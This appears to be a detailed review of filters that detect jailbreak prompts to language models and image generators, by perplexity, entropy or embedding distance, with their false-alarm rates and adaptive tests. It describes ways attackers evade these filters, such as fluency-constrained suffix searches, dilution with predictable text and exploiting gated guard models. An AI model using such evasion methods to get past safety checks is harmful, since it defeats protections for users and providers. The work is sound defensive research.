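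These are large reductions, but the test attacks came from the same family of suffix generators as the training examples. The system removed the suffix completely in 76.4% of cases. In one failure on GPT-3.5, it left two ordinary-looking words, which were enough to make the model comply. The approach also needs a main model that refuses plain harmful requests. Khachaturov and Mullins excluded Vicuna from the test because it complied with 53.5% of the requests without a suffix.

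*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for encoded or encrypted prompts that needs much less computation because it doesn't run a language model. It calculates the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, gives a single token only to strings that were common in its training data. A common English word may be one token, while an encoded version of the same word breaks into several short ones, so a low average is a sign of encoding. The filter could catch some of the encoded prompts that Ball and colleagues used to get past guard models, but a role-play jailbreak in ordinary English would have a normal average.

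### False alarms

A filter that catches attacks is only useful if it leaves most harmless prompts alone. Jain and colleagues tested their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary chatbot instructions. Whole-prompt perplexity flagged an average of 6.3% of the instructions, and windowed perplexity flagged 8.9%. Alon and Kamfonas summarise the result as roughly 7%. The rate depended strongly on which model calculated the perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking about one in ten ordinary requests "would be untenable".

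An average of this kind can hide much higher rates for particular groups of users. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* translated 300 harmful requests from a standard test set into 12 languages and ran them through its filter. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish. Because the filter responds only to wording, these results are a reasonable guide to how it would treat harmless requests.

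The paper links high rejection rates to complex word structure, as in Finnish and Hungarian. This explains only part of the pattern, since the filter rejected 1.0% of requests in Russian, which the paper also classes as complex, and 37.7% in French, which it classes as simple. Rejection rates track the writing system more closely. They were between 17% and 69% for the eight languages other than English that use the Latin alphabet, and at most 1% for Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. One possible reason is that the tokenizer breaks other scripts into very small pieces, and pairs of these pieces recur often even in a collection meant to be English. If so, the filter may also struggle to recognise garbled text in those scripts.

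Programmers are also likely to get false alarms, because code often has high perplexity. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists web addresses as another likely cause. The n-gram filter may reduce false alarms for programmers because its table includes a large collection of code, so common programming expressions should not look rare. Khachaturov and Mullins warn that their classifier may mistake unusual phrasing for an attack. With their system in place, two models scored 3% to 5% lower on two common-sense reasoning tests, possibly because the system sometimes deleted parts of ordinary questions. Scores on the other tests changed by 1.5% or less.

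Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and a filter catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter also flags about 1,000 harmless prompts, so about one flag in 12 is correct. With a rate of 7%, it flags about 70,000 harmless prompts, and only about one flag in 740 is correct. If the service blocked every flagged prompt, a user who sent 20 harmless prompts a day, each with an independent 7% chance of being flagged, would have at least one blocked on 77% of days. In practice, someone writing simple English would get few false alarms, while someone writing Finnish or pasting in code would get many.

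The share of flagged prompts that are really attacks depends on how common attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested their filter on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. They based this share on studies of real use, in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. At 4.2%, if a filter caught 95% of attacks and had a 7% false positive rate, about 37% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. But most toxic messages are not optimized jailbreaks, so the share of prompts that an unnaturalness filter could catch is probably much lower.

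Better detectors still flag harmless prompts. On the matched test set for one model, about a fifth of the alarms from Alshaalan and Rodrigues's filter were on harmless prompts, even though half the prompts were attacks. At that threshold, the filter flagged roughly one in five harmless prompts. The researchers deliberately chose harmless prompts that were hard to tell from attacks, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use, but a provider would have to measure it on its own traffic.

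False alarms can do less harm if a provider doesn't block flagged prompts outright. Jain and colleagues suggest passing these prompts to other defences or using repeated flags to identify malicious users. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their filter to decide which prompts the guard model Llama Guard should check. In the stream of 17,297 prompts, Llama Guard could skip 34% to 42%, depending on its version, with no loss in overall accuracy. Calculating perplexity or entropy takes little computation if the main model already produces the necessary probabilities while processing the prompt.

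But the order of the filters matters. All the attacks in that stream had machine-made suffixes, which the first filter was designed to detect. If the first filter did not flag a fluent handwritten jailbreak, the guard model would never check it, even if it could have recognised the request.

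## Tests in which the attacker must keep the text fluent

Most of the attackers in the fixed tests ignored the filter. An attacker who knows that a provider measures perplexity can add a fluency constraint to the search. This may make the attack harder, because it rules out many of the strings that work best. Adaptive tests measure how much harder the attack becomes.

### The first adaptive test

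Jain and colleagues ran such a test in 2023, alongside their fixed test. A GCG search tries to lower a loss, a number that shrinks as the target model comes closer to giving the response the attacker wants. For the adaptive version, they mixed in a second loss that shrinks as the prompt's perplexity falls:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss for the response + α × loss for perplexity

The weight α sets how much the search favors low perplexity, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exclusively). At α = 0.1, almost all of the prompts passed the filter on whole-prompt perplexity, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. The attack at this setting succeeded only about as often as harmful requests with nothing added, and at higher values it succeeded less often than those requests.

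Those suffixes were 20 tokens long, and shorter ones did better. Cutting them to ten tokens raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Five tokens gave results in between. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attempts would both succeed and pass the filter, compared with 5% of the 20-token attempts. Shortening the suffix may therefore have tripled the rate of attacks that do both, which suggests that the original search was far from optimal.

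Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter succeeds even against an attacker who knows about it, at least "with currently available optimizers". They explained that someone attacking an image classifier can satisfy two goals at once by changing every pixel slightly, but a search over text has to swap whole tokens. They left open whether better search methods would change the result.

### A stronger attacker

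*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues, argues that this result created "a false sense of security". Jain and colleagues had mostly tested models with little safety training, and their low-perplexity attack was weak even against Vicuna, one of the easiest targets. On this view, the attack's failure is evidence that its search method was weak, not that the filter is effective.

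The filter that Boreiko and colleagues tested is the one that stopped nearly all garbled attacks in their fixed test. It estimates the probability of each token from the token just before it:

P(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

The researchers add 1 to each pair's count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. An eight-token stretch contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over those seven. The filter blocks a prompt if any eight-token stretch has a perplexity above 38,276, the threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. Counting longer sequences did not improve the separation between attacks and natural text, because most long sequences never occur even in a trillion tokens of text.

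A threshold of 38,276 is very lenient. A model that gave each of the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, so a stretch of text can pass this filter even if the pair counts predict it worse than random guessing would. The researchers could not set the limit much lower without rejecting more ordinary text, because a model that uses only one previous token often predicts ordinary writing poorly.

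The researchers adapted the attacks by requiring prompts to pass the filter. In the 2023 test, the search balanced success against perplexity, so it could waste effort making a prompt more natural than the filter required. With a fixed requirement, the search only has to keep perplexity below the filter's threshold. Even so, the first adapted versions of PRS, a random search, were weak, and the researchers settled on the final version after talking to the attack's inventors. If they had stopped earlier, they would have reported that the filter was much stronger.

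The test used 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, each with a system prompt that told it to be safe. On average, the adapted PRS attack succeeded 82% of the time with the filter, compared with 89% without a filter. Adapted GCG succeeded 24% of the time with the filter, compared with 28% without. The same filter had held the unadapted attacks to 0% and 1%. The table gives results for six of the ten models.

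| Model | PRS, no filter | PRS, adapted to filter | GCG, no filter | GCG, adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 63% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 91% | 28% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 80% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | 46% | 45% | 14% | 14% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 95% | 70% | 60% |

In the fixed test, the filter helped by forcing attackers to use methods designed for fluency, which were weaker. That benefit disappears once PRS and GCG, the attacks that produce garbled text, are adapted to the filter. Both then beat the three methods designed for fluency, which had average success rates of 10% to 19% under the same constraint. The true rates may be somewhat higher for all of these attacks, because the classifier that judged the responses missed 18% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified.

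### What the constraint costs the attacker

Boreiko and colleagues also compared three perplexity filters on Llama 2 7B, using 50 requests: their own, one based on Llama 2's windowed perplexity, and one based on Llama 2's perplexity for the whole prompt. Each had a threshold that passed 99.9% of natural text. PRS succeeded on 90% of the requests without a filter, and the adapted attack succeeded on 62% with any of the three. The researchers did not attack the whole-prompt filter separately, because every prompt adapted to the windowed one also passed it.

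The attacker's median computation rose about 1.5-fold with the pair-counting filter, which needs only a table lookup for each candidate prompt, and about sevenfold when Llama 2 had to score the candidates. Jain and colleagues would count a sevenfold increase as a benefit, since they judge a defence partly by the resources it makes an attacker spend. Boreiko and colleagues call it "security by obscurity" because the filter looks stronger in tests when researchers run out of computing time before they find the attacks that exist.

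The absolute amounts of computation support Boreiko and colleagues. The median attack took 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations without a filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the more computationally demanding kind. A graphics processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about ten minutes for each request instead of a minute and a half. The extra time would hardly discourage someone who wanted one jailbreak, though it might discourage someone who wanted thousands of different ones.

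A stricter threshold had a larger effect. When the pair-counting filter rejected 5% of natural text instead of 0.1%, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But the lenient threshold already blocked most requests in Finnish, and Boreiko and colleagues doubt that providers would accept the higher rejection rate. They also tested the stricter threshold only on Llama 2 7B, which was relatively hard to break with the adapted attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the unadapted attack used fairly common token pairs, so a stricter threshold might hinder the attacker less there.

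An attacker who finds a few prompts that work on one model under a strict constraint may be able to reuse them on others, without running the search against the model that the filter protects. The researchers optimized prompts on Llama 2 7B under various thresholds and then sent them to larger models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. For most of these models, the success rate stayed high even for prompts made under the stricter thresholds.

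### Low perplexity without readable text

The adapted PRS prompts contain more common words than the unadapted ones, but the words do not form sentences, so the prompts would not fool a person. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 fell from about 784,000 to about 56,000, still far above the windowed Llama 2 filter's threshold of 5,000. That filter would therefore probably block prompts adapted to the pair-counting filter. The attack had a 62% success rate against each filter when it was adapted to each separately. If a provider ran both filters, the attacker would have to get one prompt past both, which ought to be harder, though how much harder is unknown.

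Perplexity can also fall below the natural range while part of the prompt remains gibberish. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) used the word "purple" as a harmless stand-in for harmful output. A defence succeeded if the model never produced the word, so the test measured whether a defence could enforce a rule without any dispute about what counts as harmful. The researchers trained three models of about seven billion parameters to avoid the word and added a filter based on perplexity and prompt length.

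The defence stopped every attack that used an ordinary GCG suffix. The researchers then adapted the prompts by adding enough predictable text to lower their average perplexity. Against these prompts, the defence stopped 0% of attacks for one model, 6.7% for another and 24.2% for the third. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack, which is too strong a claim for the prompts they tested. If nearly every attack scores below every natural prompt, a filter that also flags unusually low perplexity will catch those attacks. An attacker who knew about such a filter could aim for the ordinary perplexity range, so the filter might not stay effective. Windowed perplexity is a more obvious remedy for dilution, but Boreiko and colleagues later got past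 windowed filters too.

Repetition has a similar effect. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied malicious text planted in documents that an AI system looks up. Measured with GPT-2, 100 malicious documents had higher perplexity than 100 clean ones, but when the same material appeared more than once in a document, its perplexity fell below that of clean text.

These results all reflect a gap between perplexity and what people mean by fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows the same gap in text unrelated to jailbreaks. Among several passages written by language models, one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected way had the highest. A filter using these scores would have flagged the well-formed passage and passed the repetitions.

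Attackers can also close the gap between low perplexity and fluent text. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) first used a search that favoured low perplexity, but it produced text that looked like nonsense to people or repeated the same token dozens of times. One such prompt had a perplexity of only 17.6 under Llama 2. They then penalised repetition and averaged the perplexity over several models, because nonsense that has low perplexity under one model seldom has low perplexity under two or three.

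The new prompts are rambling but consist mostly of recognisable phrases. They got Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B to comply with more than 93% of the requests in AdvBench while keeping perplexity below 33, close to the figure of 30 assumed earlier for ordinary prose. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, complied with 95%, but only at higher perplexity. The search that Jain and colleagues used in 2023 could not find prompts that both had low perplexity and worked as jailbreaks. Within a year, Thompson and Sklar had found such prompts for models with much stronger safety training. The counting argument allows for this result, since even a strict limit on perplexity leaves an enormous number of strings to search.

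### Looking for a sustained change in entropy

If the average no longer separates attacks from ordinary prompts, the order of the tokens still might. Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their entropy filter around this idea. They calculate the entropy of each next-token prediction as

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely and 3 bits if eight are. Perplexity depends instead on how unlikely the token that actually followed was.

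They expected fluent attacks to have high entropy because, where many continuations are plausible, a search can choose among many tokens without making the text look strange. Fluent suffixes should therefore tend to pass through places where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. The filter checks for this using the running total of scores described earlier.

Its baseline is the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens, which a few odd tokens cannot distort much. To score a token, the filter subtracts this baseline from the token's entropy and divides the result by 1.48 times the median distance of the system prompt's entropies from the baseline. The factor of 1.48 makes that distance comparable to a standard deviation. When the filter raises an alarm, it takes the first token after the total was last zero as the likely start of the suffix.

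Suppose the baseline is 2 bits and the scaled distance is 0.5. Five tokens with entropies of 2.3, 1.6, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4 bits have scores of 0.6, −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The running total goes 0.6, 0, 1.0, 2.2, 3.0. Although none of the five entropies is unusual alone, a filter with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm at the fifth token and places the start of the suffix at the third.

On the perplexity-matched test set, where its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.91, the filter also gave a useful estimate of where the attack began. On Llama 2 7B, 80% of its alarms fell inside a suffix, and none came before one. With windowed perplexity, 17% to 46% of alarms fell inside a suffix, depending on the window. A provider could use the estimated location to delete the suffix, then answer or refuse the original request.

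The entropy filter also raised fewer false alarms on unusual but harmless text. In another test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, as technical or multilingual requests might have. The entropy filter caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of the harmless prompts. A windowed perplexity filter, at the threshold that gave it the best overall score, flagged 99% of the harmless prompts.

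The entropy filter lost its lead over windowed perplexity when the researchers set the threshold using four types of attack and tested it on the fifth. Its average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity. The comparison slightly favored windowed perplexity, because the researchers chose the best window for each test after seeing the results, which a provider couldn't do. But a provider also can't know which attack will come next, so this test is closer to real use than one in which every type of attack helps to set the threshold.

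None of the attackers adapted to the entropy filter. Some of their searches for suffixes favoured low perplexity and others tried to fool the guard model Llama Guard, but none tried to keep entropy steady. Perplexity filters also did well until attackers adapted to them. The method that Boreiko and colleagues used could be tried against an entropy filter, because it requires only that the attacker can check whether a candidate passes, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate entropy. A secret system prompt might help the defender, because the attacker could only guess the baseline. It is not known how much this would help, or whether having to keep entropy steady would weaken the attacks.

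### A cheap filter in front of a guard model

When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their filter to decide which prompts reached Llama Guard, the share of Llama Guard calls it avoided depended on the threshold. At the threshold with the best F1 score, it avoided 17% to 22% of them, the range given in their plain-language summary. The figures of 34% and 42% given earlier come from thresholds where the F1 score equals the best one when rounded to two decimal places.

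With the gate at those thresholds, the first version of Llama Guard caught 82% of the 724 attacks, down from 85% without it, so about 20 more got through. The F1 scores were still equal because there were also fewer false alarms. The gate saved 7,301 calls to the guard model. At 0.55 seconds each, that is a little over an hour of processing out of about two hours and 40 minutes.

The more serious risk, already mentioned, is that harmful requests without a suffix never reach the guard model. This is likely because Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that user requests have entropy similar to the system prompt's whether they are "normal or malicious", and that only an optimized suffix changes the entropy.

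At the larger saving reported for the first version of Llama Guard, the gate kept about 43% of the harmless prompts from reaching the guard model. If harmful requests without a suffix scored like those prompts, the gate would also keep roughly 43% of them from being checked. The main model would still refuse many of these, especially the bluntly worded ones. A handwritten jailbreak is more dangerous because its author designed it to get past those refusals.

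A different kind of gate caused the same sort of failure. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defence that gave further protection only to prompts a classifier rated as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. A cleared request was therefore more than four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

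Some of that difference may have another cause. Requests that look harmless to a classifier may also look harmless to the main model, which would then have complied with many of them even with the extra protection. Bayoumi and colleagues still removed the gate and protected every request, accepting the drawbacks for harmless requests too. Their gate was at least designed to judge risk. An entropy gate is not, so it should be even less likely to forward a fluent harmful request. A provider could avoid the problem by running the entropy filter alongside the guard model, which would also catch some suffixes that the guard misses, but this would give up the saving.

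### Newer attacks on older models

The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026. Jain and colleagues used models from 2023, and the newest models Boreiko and colleagues attacked are from 2024. Alshaalan and Rodrigues published in 2026, but the newest model they used, Qwen2.5, is also from 2024. Adaptive tests of perplexity filters on models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Pratap and colleagues included recent models such as Granite 4.1, but their jailbreaks were mostly public ones that nobody had tuned to the filter.

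The attacks have improved faster than the models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) presents a search guided towards fluent text and tests it against a much stricter filter than the one Boreiko and colleagues used. For each target model, the researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of perplexity in 5,000 English chat requests, so the filter would reject one ordinary request in ten. The average attack prompt still scored far below the threshold, as the table shows.

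| Target model | Filter threshold | Average perplexity of attacks | Average when a guard model is also present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 378 | 78 | 123 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 536 | 105 | 181 |
| Mistral 7B | 245 | 44 | 79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 304 | 66 | 110 |

These results weaken the case for a stricter threshold. Tightening the filter made PRS less effective because PRS starts from gibberish and makes it just natural enough to pass. A search that stays close to ordinary prose still has many prompts to choose from that pass the filter, even when the filter rejects 10% of normal requests.

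The last column shows a possible benefit of combining filters. When the defence also included a guard model, the average perplexity of the attack prompts rose by 57% to 77%. This suggests that evading a filter based on meaning makes it harder to keep the text natural. But the averages stayed well under the thresholds, so the rise would have done little to help the perplexity filter.

Other recent attacks show the same pattern, although most are fluent by design and did not adapt to a particular filter. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) found that a perplexity filter reduced its attack's success rate by less than 3 percentage points. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) generated jailbreaks with diffusion language models, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. It found that the jailbreaks had perplexity comparable to that of ordinary user prompts.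 In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), perplexity filtering left the attack's success rate almost unchanged.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) compared garbled and fluent prompts aimed at Llama 3.1 8B by discarding those with the highest perplexity. Raising the share to be discarded from 10% to 20% reduced the number of surviving garbled GCG prompts from 424 to 213. Each of three fluent methods lost at most two of its 1,040 prompts.

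Length as well as fluency affects whether a filter catches a suffix, as the ten-token suffixes in the 2023 test had suggested. The suffixes in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) averaged about three tokens, and the paper's perplexity filter never flagged them. The comparison also included four older attacks with 20-token suffixes. Behind the filter, the one that favoured fluent text succeeded 26% of the time and the other three never did.

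*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) produced suffixes with a median perplexity of 23 and notes that a provider could detect these suffixes better by scoring them without the request in front. The provider would need to know where the suffix begins, which the entropy filter could estimate, at least against attackers who had not adapted to it.

The age of the target models affects only part of these results. Whether a prompt passes a perplexity filter depends on its text and on the model that scores it, so replacing the target with a newer model would not by itself make fluent prompts easier for the filter to detect. The older tests provide little evidence about whether those prompts would still jailbreak a newer model. Newer models were not consistently safer even among those that Boreiko and colleagues tested. Adapted PRS succeeded 63% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 96% on Llama 3.1 8B.

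An attacker can also have a language model write the prompts, which produces ordinary text without a separate fluency constraint. Boreiko and colleagues found that PAIR, an attack of this type, was much weaker than PRS, with PAIR's success rate averaging 13%. But a similar attack tested by Bayoumi and colleagues, which could revise its prompt up to ten times, succeeded on 74% of requests to an undefended Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 34% for a single try with the benchmark's own prompts. They did not test a perplexity filter, but such prompts contain little for one to detect.

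Much of the gap between 13% and 74% comes from how the two groups set up their tests. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a system prompt that stressed safety, while the undefended models in the other study had a plain one. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups used, PAIR succeeded 4% of the time in the first study, while the benchmark's prompts succeeded 22% of the time in the second with no attack. The average of 13% is a poor guide to how well fluent attacks work against a model without a protective system prompt. Repeated attempts also mattered more than skill. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker still succeeded on 70 when it never saw the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed.

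## Image-generator experiments: odd prompts and embedding distance

Most harmless prompts to a language model are sentences, but many prompts to an image generator are lists of fragments, such as "old lighthouse, storm, oil painting, dramatic light, highly detailed". No grammar connects the fragments, so a language model often assigns a low probability to the next one. A filter that flags unnatural text is therefore more likely to flag harmless prompts when it is used with an image generator.

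### How odd ordinary image prompts look

In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how odd the prompts in I2P are. I2P is a standard set of user-written prompts for testing whether generators produce inappropriate pictures. They ran the same measurements on one optimized attack, Ring-A-Bell, and on two versions of a fluent attack.

| Prompts | Flagged by a gibberish detector | Mean perplexity |
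|---|---|---|
| Original I2P prompts | 51% | 505 |
| Optimized attack | 100% | 4,736 |
| Fluent attack, two versions | 26% and 33% | 569 and 653 |

The gibberish detector flagged people's own prompts more often than the fluent attacks. A provider that blocked every prompt the detector flagged would stop the optimized attack, but it would also block half of the prompts from people who write like the I2P users and let through at least two thirds of the fluent attack prompts.

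Perplexity does somewhat better. The optimized attack's mean perplexity is about nine times that of the original prompts, so a threshold between the two would probably block many of the attack's prompts. The fluent attacks' means are only 13% and 29% above the original prompts' mean, which makes it hard to separate them with a threshold.

I2P consists of prompts linked to inappropriate pictures, so the 51% is not a false positive rate. But neither measurement depends on what a prompt asks for, so harmless prompts in the same style would probably score similarly.

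Researchers who test filters for image generators usually measure false positives on photo captions, which are complete sentences such as "a woman walks a dog along a beach". A filter that rarely flags captions may still flag many prompts written as lists of fragments. Most of the false positive rates below were measured on captions, so they may not hold for such prompts.

### Two uses of distance

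An embedding-distance check can ignore differences in style, provided that a list of fragments and a sentence about the same scene have similar embeddings.

A check for closeness to banned concepts filters by meaning and can miss any harm that nobody listed. A check for distance from ordinary prompts is closer to an unnaturalness filter. It needs no list, but it can flag harmless users whose prompts differ from the sample the developers treated as ordinary.

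Closeness to banned concepts has an advantage over perplexity as a sign of attack. Many optimized prompts for image generators depend on having nearly the same embedding as the forbidden request, so moving the embedding away to avoid detection is likely to change the picture too. Lowering a prompt's perplexity does not directly conflict with producing the forbidden picture.

### Why raw distance fails

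The simplest check uses the encoder's existing embeddings to measure the cosine similarity between the prompt and each banned concept. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, tested this with CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion. On prompts in which optimized text replaced the banned word, the AUROC was 0.504, about chance. BERTScore, a BERT-based similarity measure, scored 0.481.

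One reason is that a prompt's embedding represents the whole scene, and the harmful part may contribute little to it. Suppose an embedding had only two entries, one for the general content of a scene and one for violence, and the banned concept was (0, 1). A detailed violent scene at (6, 2) would have a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the concept, while a short, harmless prompt about a kitchen knife at (2, 1) would have a similarity of 0.45. Any threshold that caught the violent scene would also flag the knife prompt. Whole-prompt perplexity is diluted in the same way.

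CLIP's training also doesn't specifically separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, since it is meant to match texts with pictures. When Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of both kinds of prompt, the two groups were mixed together.

Raw distance can rank prompts in the wrong order. On a test set of I2P prompts and harmless photo captions, CLIP similarity had an AUROC of 0.299, so the captions usually scored closer to the banned concepts than the I2P prompts did. Dilution might explain this if the I2P prompts contained many words about style and lighting, but the researchers did not test that.

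### Latent Guard

Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and learned a better way to measure distance from its output. Their filter, Latent Guard, works as follows:

1. A language model writes an unsafe prompt for each of 578 banned concepts, many times over. It then removes the harmful part of each prompt and leaves the rest alone, so that "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed".
2. The CLIP encoder turns the concepts and prompts into embeddings. The researchers freeze the encoder, meaning that training does not change it, so the image generator works exactly as before.
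3. A small added network maps these embeddings into a new space. It gives each token in the prompt a weight according to its relevance to the concept under test. For the concept "murder", the token "murdered" should count for much more than "man".
4. Training adjusts the added network so that each concept lies close to the unsafe prompt written for it and far from the other prompts.
5. In use, the filter compares a prompt with every concept on the list and blocks it if the cosine similarity to any one of them exceeds a threshold.

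Step 4 uses contrastive training, which teaches a network by comparing examples. With one matching prompt u for a concept c, the standard form of the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(c, u)/T) / (exp(s(c, u)/T) + Σ exp(s(c, n)/T)) ]

where s is cosine similarity, T is a constant and the sum runs over the non-matching prompts n. Suppose T is 0.1, the matching prompt has a similarity of 0.8, and the only non-matching prompt has a similarity of 0.7. The loss is then 0.31. If training pushes the non-matching prompt down to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002. Most of the pressure therefore falls on harmless prompts that lie almost as close to the concept as the harmful one.

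The table gives AUROC for three versions of the test. The unsafe prompts contained the banned word, a synonym for it, or optimized text in its place.

| Method | Banned word | Synonym | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| BERTScore | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 |
| Latent Guard, trained without safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |

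Trained without safe prompts, the network does well only when the banned word itself appears. It may have learned to recognise that word, or the kind of scene that usually surrounds it. A safe counterpart has the same surroundings, so the network can tell the two prompts apart only by responding to the part that changed. However, the researchers removed every safe prompt from this version, not just the matching counterparts, so the experiment shows that safe examples matter a great deal but not how much of the benefit comes from pairing them.

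Latent Guard also reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the optimized text for 145 concepts it had never seen in training. A provider can therefore add a concept, such as the name of a new politician, without retraining. The added network has 1.3 million parameters, and checking a prompt against 578 concepts adds about a millisecond.

The list determines what the filter can catch. On Unsafe Diffusion, a separate collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79% with the full list to 60% with half of it and 55% with a tenth, which is little better than guessing.

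The optimized text in the main test also favored Latent Guard, because Liu and colleagues made it by searching for text with nearly the same CLIP embedding as the original unsafe prompt, which preserves the signal that Latent Guard measures. They did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. A seven-billion-parameter language model, asked directly whether each prompt was unsafe, classified 87% of the prompts in this test correctly, compared with 83% for Latent Guard. The language model took 0.38 seconds per prompt, so Latent Guard's main advantage here was speed.

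Other researchers got much weaker results. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Latent Guard on more than 30,000 prompts, including photo captions, openly harmful prompts and five types of attack. It caught 50% of the harmful prompts and flagged 14% of the captions. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of captions, it caught 17% of the harmful prompts. Its AUROC was 0.76.

Disguise explained only some of Latent Guard's misses. It caught 24% of the prompts from SneakyPrompt, the attack that replaced the names of cats and dogs in the harmless example earlier, and only 36% of 200 openly sexual or bloody prompts collected by the attack's inventors. These figures come from researchers presenting a competing filter, but Latent Guard also did worse on unfamiliar data in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where its AUROC was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on the mixture of I2P prompts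 and captions.

### GuardT2I

*GuardT2I* (2024) tries to make the odd prompt readable instead of measuring distance. A language model translates the encoder's embedding of the prompt into natural language. According to Zhang and colleagues, a blacklist and a prompt classifier then check that text. If an optimized prompt works because its embedding resembles that of a forbidden scene, the translation should describe the scene in plain words, which a simple filter can recognise.

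This design translates a prompt's embedding into a readable sentence, so the classifier can judge an unnatural prompt by its meaning. It could also help with fragments, because the classifier would judge a description of the scene instead of the user's list. A person can also read the translation to see why the system blocked a prompt. But the design depends on an accurate translation, because the later stages can't detect a harmful embedding that the translator has turned into a harmless sentence.

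In tests by its developers, *GuardT2I* outperformed moderation tools from OpenAI and Microsoft by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues found that it caught 71% of harmful prompts and flagged 8% of captions, with an AUROC of 0.92. The translation helped most with the strangest text, as *GuardT2I* caught all of the garbled Ring-A-Bell prompts and 88% of those from SneakyPrompt, but only about 60% of the I2P prompts.

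*SafeGuider* reports far more false alarms for the same filter. In that test, GuardT2I blocked 48% of harmless captions from COCO, a collection of photo captions, and 73% of those from another set. Wang and colleagues also used COCO but measured 8%.

Different thresholds probably explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave GuardT2I the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms on their training data. They also removed captions containing sensitive words, which would have lowered the false positive rate. A stricter threshold in the SafeGuider test would produce more false alarms and fewer misses. The misses mostly fit this explanation, since 6.5% of SneakyPrompt prompts passed GuardT2I in the SafeGuider test, compared with 12% in the other test. A provider could not predict GuardT2I's false positive rate from either paper.

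### SafeGuider and the end-of-sequence embedding

SafeGuider (2025) classifies a single embedding, that of the end-of-sequence token the encoder adds to every prompt. It doesn't use a list of concepts or a translation. In CLIP, each position can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the end-of-sequence position takes in the whole prompt.

The researchers trained a three-layer network on the 768 numbers in that embedding. They used 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attacks, holding back about a fifth of the data for testing. Some attacks were word substitutions, which replace explicit language with innocent-sounding language and are meant to read naturally. The others were symbol-based attacks, which contain strings that mean nothing to a reader. The network gives each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags prompts that score 0.5 or lower.

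The table gives the share of prompts for sexual content that passed each filter. I2P, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D come from sources that SafeGuider's training data did not include.

| Test set | Type of attack | SafeGuider | GuardT2I | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META | Word substitution | 2.05% | 26.33% | 96.87% |
| I2P | Word substitution | 5.48% | 25.46% | 91.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | Word substitution | 2.78% | 6.50% | 33.00% |
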